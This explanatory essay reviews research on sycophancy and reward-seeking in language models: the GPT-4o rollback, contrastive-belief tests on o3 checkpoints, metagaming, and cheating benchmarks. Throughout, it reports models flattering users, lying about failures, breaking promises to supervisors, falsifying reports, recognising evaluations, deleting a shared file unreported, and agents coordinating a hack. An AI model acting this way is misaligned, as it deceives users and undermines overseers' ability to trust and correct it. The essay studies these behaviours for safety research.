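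Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

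The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the reward. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a reward based on their ratings will encourage flattery, and the flattering model will then score well in a trial based on user ratings. The testers' impressions were useful because they came from a different source.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help when users later regret advice they liked, but not when they never discover it was wrong. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Neither account quantifies how much each training change contributed, so the episode is weaker evidence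 about causes than a controlled experiment.

### Habit, belief or approval

A model may give sycophantic answers because it wants approval, because it has learned a habit of agreeing, or because it has taken the user's claim as evidence and come to believe it. The answers alone don't show which of these explanations is correct, but they predict different behaviour once the model knows that the judge is absent or better informed.

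| Source of sycophancy | Nobody will judge the answer | The judge knows the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of agreement | Still agrees with the user | Still agrees with the user |
| Goal of approval | Has no reason to agree | Gives the correct answer if it can |
| False belief that the user is right | Still agrees with the user | Still agrees, and expects the judge to |

A habit and a false belief produce the same entries in this table, but we can distinguish them by varying the evidence. A model that treats a claim as evidence should defer more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger, and should give up a low-confidence answer more readily than a high-confidence one.

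Yao and colleagues' results only partly fit the belief explanation. Even the models that had only learned to predict text gave more weight to a professor. But a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation. Much of the shift therefore came from naming the option.

The belief explanation fits less well when a user objects and proposes another answer. OLMo-2 then abandoned every correct answer it had given to the fifth of questions it was most certain about. Qwen2.5 Instruct behaved more as if it were weighing evidence. It gave way almost always when it was least certain and about a quarter of the time when it was most certain. The models gave a single answer without reasoning first, and the tests didn't vary who would judge it, so we can't tell whether the models gave way out of habit or because they had a goal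 of winning approval.

Williams and colleagues' model looks more like an approval-seeker, because it flattered the users who rewarded flattery and not the others. But habits triggered by different descriptions of users could produce the same pattern. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That might reflect a false belief about what helps people, or an excuse. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reveal what caused an answer.

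Changing what the model is told about its judge is a more direct test. Most of the arithmetic models that Harris and colleagues trained responded to such a change, which they would not have done if they were acting from a fixed habit, but their training had explicitly linked descriptions of the evaluator to reward. Experimenters could run a cleaner version with the booking assistant by telling it, truthfully, that the user can now see the tool's error messages. It should start admitting failures if it lied for approval, but keep claiming success if it did so out of habit, even though the user can see the errors.

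### Better information for the judge

Several of these studies also changed the judge or the reward and measured what happened.

| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness | Accuracy rose, and the models misled people far less often |
| Sharma and colleagues replaced Claude 2's reward model with one that always preferred the truth | Sycophantic answers to the hardest misconceptions fell from about 75% to 25% |
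| Lang and colleagues corrected for what the judge couldn't see | Training found the best policy in three of four small examples where ordinary training had failed |
| Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from training | Harm often fell, but subtler manipulation sometimes replaced it |
| Williams and colleagues mixed in existing safety data | Little reduction in harm, but better scores on standard tests |

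Rewards based on the truth gave the best results, but they are also the hardest to extend because they need an answer key or a complete set of tests. Sharma and colleagues chose the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The 25% in the second row probably reflects a limit of selection, since even a perfect judge can't select a truthful answer if the model never wrote one.

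Gathering more human opinions may not show which answer is true. Sharma and colleagues asked people without internet access to choose between a persuasive sycophantic answer and a helpful correction. The answers couldn't flatter these people's own views, because they hadn't stated the misconception themselves, but they still chose less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They needed a way to check the facts. Where judges do share the user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues predict that having someone other than the user rate the answers would help, but they didn't test this.

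Correcting for what the judge cannot see requires less information about each answer but much more about the judge. Lang and colleagues used a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. The method failed in one example because a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had tried to suppress errors, so the difference in value between the two cases could not be inferred from the judge's choices. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the same kind of ambiguity would remain.

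Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the earlier example, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents agreement from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Decoupled approval, which protected small agents' feedback from tampering, would not prevent sycophancy here, because the judge's error depends on the answer under review.

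Williams and colleagues tried a second judge as a filter, but it also missed some harmful behaviour. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to flag as harmful.

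## Tests of whether frontier models follow the task or the grader

Telling the booking assistant that users can see its error messages would show why it lies, but only if it believed the message and didn't treat it as a test. We can't safely assume either with frontier models, the most capable models available.

A prompt can sometimes show clearly whether a model follows the task or the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The request came with a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

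Their longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives examples of how such tests can mislead. When a prompt described a conflict between the grader and the users, one model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. Another believed the grader's stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. A model can therefore appear to put people ahead of the grader while trying to satisfy the grader it thinks is actually scoring it.

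### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They change this belief by training the model rather than by stating the belief in a prompt.

The tests start from an invented fact, such as that OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, which build a list in one line of Python, than to for-loops, which take several. A language model writes about 4,600 documents based on this fact, including blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. The model under test then trains on these documents as it would on ordinary text. A claim that a company's leadership insists on for-loops would look implausible in a prompt, but models tend to treat claims learned through this training much like their other knowledge. The documents never show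 an AI system acting on the grader's scoring, because the model could then imitate that system.

Teaching a model only that the grader likes comprehensions isn't enough to show whom it is trying to please, because it may conclude that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions, decided that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

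The team therefore gives the grader and another party opposite preferences, then trains a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. Let $f$ be the use of comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developer. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses comprehensions. In the first term the grader prefers them and the developer prefers loops, and in the second it is the other way round. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is then 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that always wrote comprehensions out of habit would have a gap of zero.

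### Changes during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The documents covered three coding-style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop at once. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional European law. Testing every pair of parties in both directions required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

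The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, trended upward during training, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, but they should also have grown if later checkpoints had only become more obedient to anyone the documents described. The team also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chance to recall them, and concluded that neither explained the rise.

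The rise was clear in a set of short Python tasks and in a task about promises, but mixed in two of the other evaluations. Ten of the 14 evaluations tested an ethical choice within a coding task, such as whether to disable a monitor. The team included these because it expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading, so the average may not represent routine programming.

The task about promises was also used for a test with higher stakes than the one about quotation marks. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

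| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which puts the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. In one transcript that the team selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, that an honest admission would fail them, and that it should break the promise.

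The late checkpoint's honesty depended more on the grader than the early one's did, but it wasn't uniformly lower. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early one (9% against 24%), even though the leadership in that version of the test wanted the task finished.

Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewards honesty did. The checkpoint may already have assumed that graders reward finished tasks. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the models more honest in general. The difference between two copies can still show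 which party had more influence, but 40% and 24% are poor estimates of what the early checkpoint would have done if nothing but its beliefs had changed.

### Models with known targets

To check that the method isn't biased towards graders, the team trained three versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. For example, it found that the grader-pleasing version favoured graders over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

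The method also worked for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions on the other three evaluations, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on all three. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the version than to the method, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its target least well. It had still moved towards users compared with the original. The explanation is plausible, but it means a model trained to please users can look like a grader-follower in some settings. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap in either one.

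The fine-tuning changed the three versions' behavior as well as their beliefs. In a separate test, they acted for their intended party in 67–72% of cases before fine-tuning and 37–46% afterwards. Even then, they acted for that party about three times as often as for either of the other parties.

A more independent check used models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack by editing the files that tested their code. On the short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original GPT-OSS-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's impression was that the training had affected GPT-OSS-120b more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the trained models had learned something broader than that specific hack.

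Yudelson and Ivanov also trained versions of these two models to hack, but they saw almost none of the wider misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported. The findings are compatible because a model can become more sensitive to graders without becoming malicious when no grader is involved.

### What a gap in the grader's favour could mean

Højmark and colleagues found good evidence that the late o3 checkpoint used beliefs about graders to choose its actions, because a fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced the same behaviour in both copies. The rise during training also fits the models in which reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning about reward. However, the rise comes from a single run, and vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3.

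The style preferences are artificial, and there is little reason to care about them apart from who holds them. They therefore measure influence cleanly but test loyalty only weakly, because a model that would never harm a user to please a grader might still use the grader's preferred style of quotation marks. The documents also gave models a reason to respect the grader's taste. In one, graders treat consistent use of comprehensions as a strong sign of expertise in Python, so a model that wanted to write good code could follow the grader's preferences over the users'. This explanation works less well for the broken promises, where the choice was between honesty and finishing the task.

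The method doesn't distinguish terminal reward-seeking, in which a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake, from instrumental reward-seeking, in which approval is a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. If graders lost their power over the model, a terminal reward-seeker might look for another grader to please, while an instrumental one would be free to pursue its other aim.

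A model can also follow a grader without wanting the reward signal itself. In the apricot example, one robot might serve whatever the observer prefers, while another might want the button pressed by any means. If they came to believe that the observer preferred plums, both would serve plums. Only an opportunity to press the button themselves would distinguish them. The o3 checkpoints learned what a grader liked and could satisfy it through their ordinary work. The main tests gave the checkpoints no opportunity to get a high score without the grader's approval, so the results can't show whether they would have taken one.

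Siding with the developer would not have shown that a model cared about the world either, because the model could follow OpenAI's leadership to get the leadership's approval, which is another signal. The method compares the influence of only a few chosen parties, and it may omit a stronger influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

A gap near zero would also be hard to interpret. The team had to revise its documents and training settings many times to get reliable results. Even then, models sometimes failed to use an implanted belief in complicated tasks, though they could state it when asked. A small gap might therefore mean that the model doesn't seek reward, or only that it didn't use the belief during the task.

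### Unprompted reasoning about graders

Developers can also watch for reasoning about graders that nobody has tried to induce. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examined o3's written reasoning during the same capabilities training. The study uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, a model might wonder whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

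Metagaming became more common during training, both in tests of alignment and in hard engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly said the situation looked like an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training hadn't included any alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in the report-falsification task, where the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

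The incentives in a task affected how much o3 reasoned about evaluation. In one test, the model was told that a high score on a set of questions would stop its deployment, and over training it reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation. This reasoning did not increase in a version where a low score would stop deployment.

Later safety training had inconsistent effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3 in three tests.

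| Test | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | no rate given |
| Answering questions when a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Reporting readings that exceed a limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether the apparent success in the last row meant that the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In a related comparison in *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 again scored lower than the late checkpoint. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also saw models reason more about the reward process when capabilities training continued after safety training, so the effect of safety training may not last.

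Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The first rate counts conversations and the second counts replies, and they come from different models. Both include only reasoning that a model put into words and an automated filter noticed. During training, o3 began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for its overseers, and the researchers recognised this only after a lot of reading.

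Models can also represent a grader internally without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's findings about its models' internal activity, taken from the system cards it publishes with new models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 had different internal representations for environments that were easy to exploit and those that weren't, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell.

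That last experiment is stronger evidence than a remark in a transcript because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour. But the effects were mostly on style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour. A model could tailor its presentation to a grader and still pursue the task itself.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably match its actions. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that when o3 did something misaligned, its written reasoning often didn't make clear why.

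### How often models cheat

Cheating is easier to count than reward-seeking because an evaluator can look for specific actions. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

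The differences in cheating rates are too large to dismiss, and they are evidence against the idea that capable models inevitably cheat often. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, cheating included actions such as searching the internet for a solution or attacking a system outside the task. The rates for five OpenAI and Anthropic models ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, according to the Chinese-language report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating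 cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked afterwards. AISI cautioned that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

### Why cheating doesn't reveal a motive

In one Gray Swan scenario described by Faisal, an agent was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Three explanations would each predict this deletion. The agent may have cared about the task but understood it too literally, since the deletion did free up space. It may have expected a grader to check only how much space was free. Or it may have learned to delete large files whenever storage ran low, without thinking about the task or the grader.

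*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the evaluator METR, covers a July incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even a breach this serious doesn't by itself show an agent's motive, because an agent could join such an attack to finish its task, to raise its score or because other agents had already joined.

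Some cheating seems to have little to do with the score. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents could see a record of their teammates' work, which sometimes included a cheat that passed the visible tests. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, nearly every agent copied it. Most also copied it when the record marked it as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

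An agent that wanted only a high score would have little reason to copy something it expected the grader to reject. Imitation better explains the copying, though some agents may have doubted the label or hoped for a more lenient grader. The label still made a difference, so approval probably mattered too. The cheating also carried over to new problems. With an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. They might have formed a habit of cheating or learned what this grader accepts.

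The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* draws a similar distinction between "reward-instilled reflexes" and "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author could easily get Claude Opus to agree that a user disliked work that only looked successful, but found it almost impossible to stop it producing such work. A model trying to please the user, or even a gullible judge of the user's satisfaction, should have adapted. One of the metagaming researchers replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cited the contrastive experiments. The essay's author accepted this but still held that much of the bad behaviour in everyday use is more like a reflex.

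Both could be right about different situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some kinds of task and not others. A reader of the essay suggested that this depends on how easily the model can guess what the grader checks. When a training task has simple tests, the model can guess what they check and aim for that. When the grader uses many criteria and the task looks like real work, guessing is harder, and doing what the user wants may be the easiest way to score well.

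Low cheating rates are just as ambiguous. A model that rarely cheats may care about the task, or it may have learned that graders now penalise cheating. It may also have recognised the scenario as a test. GPT-5.5 did this when a prompt described users whose wishes conflicted with a grader's criteria, and it then wrote its code the way the users wanted. Anthropic has said that its pre-release audits didn't warn it of misalignment as severe as its models later showed in cybersecurity incidents. It found no single root cause for those incidents.

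Why a model cheats also affects what its cheating rate predicts about its behavior elsewhere. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that such a model will cause more serious trouble when the stakes are higher. That is likely if the model wants the score and the score still matters in the new setting. If it has only learned a trick for passing software tests, the trick may not work anywhere else.

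Implanting contrastive beliefs in a model could help explain the low rates. Experimenters could train one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra to believe that graders reward cheating and users object to it, and another to believe the reverse, then run both through Gray Swan's scenarios. If the first copy cheated much more, the low rate would have depended on what the model believed graders reward. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that the method will keep working on more capable models, which may detect the implanted belief and hide the behaviour the test is meant to reveal.
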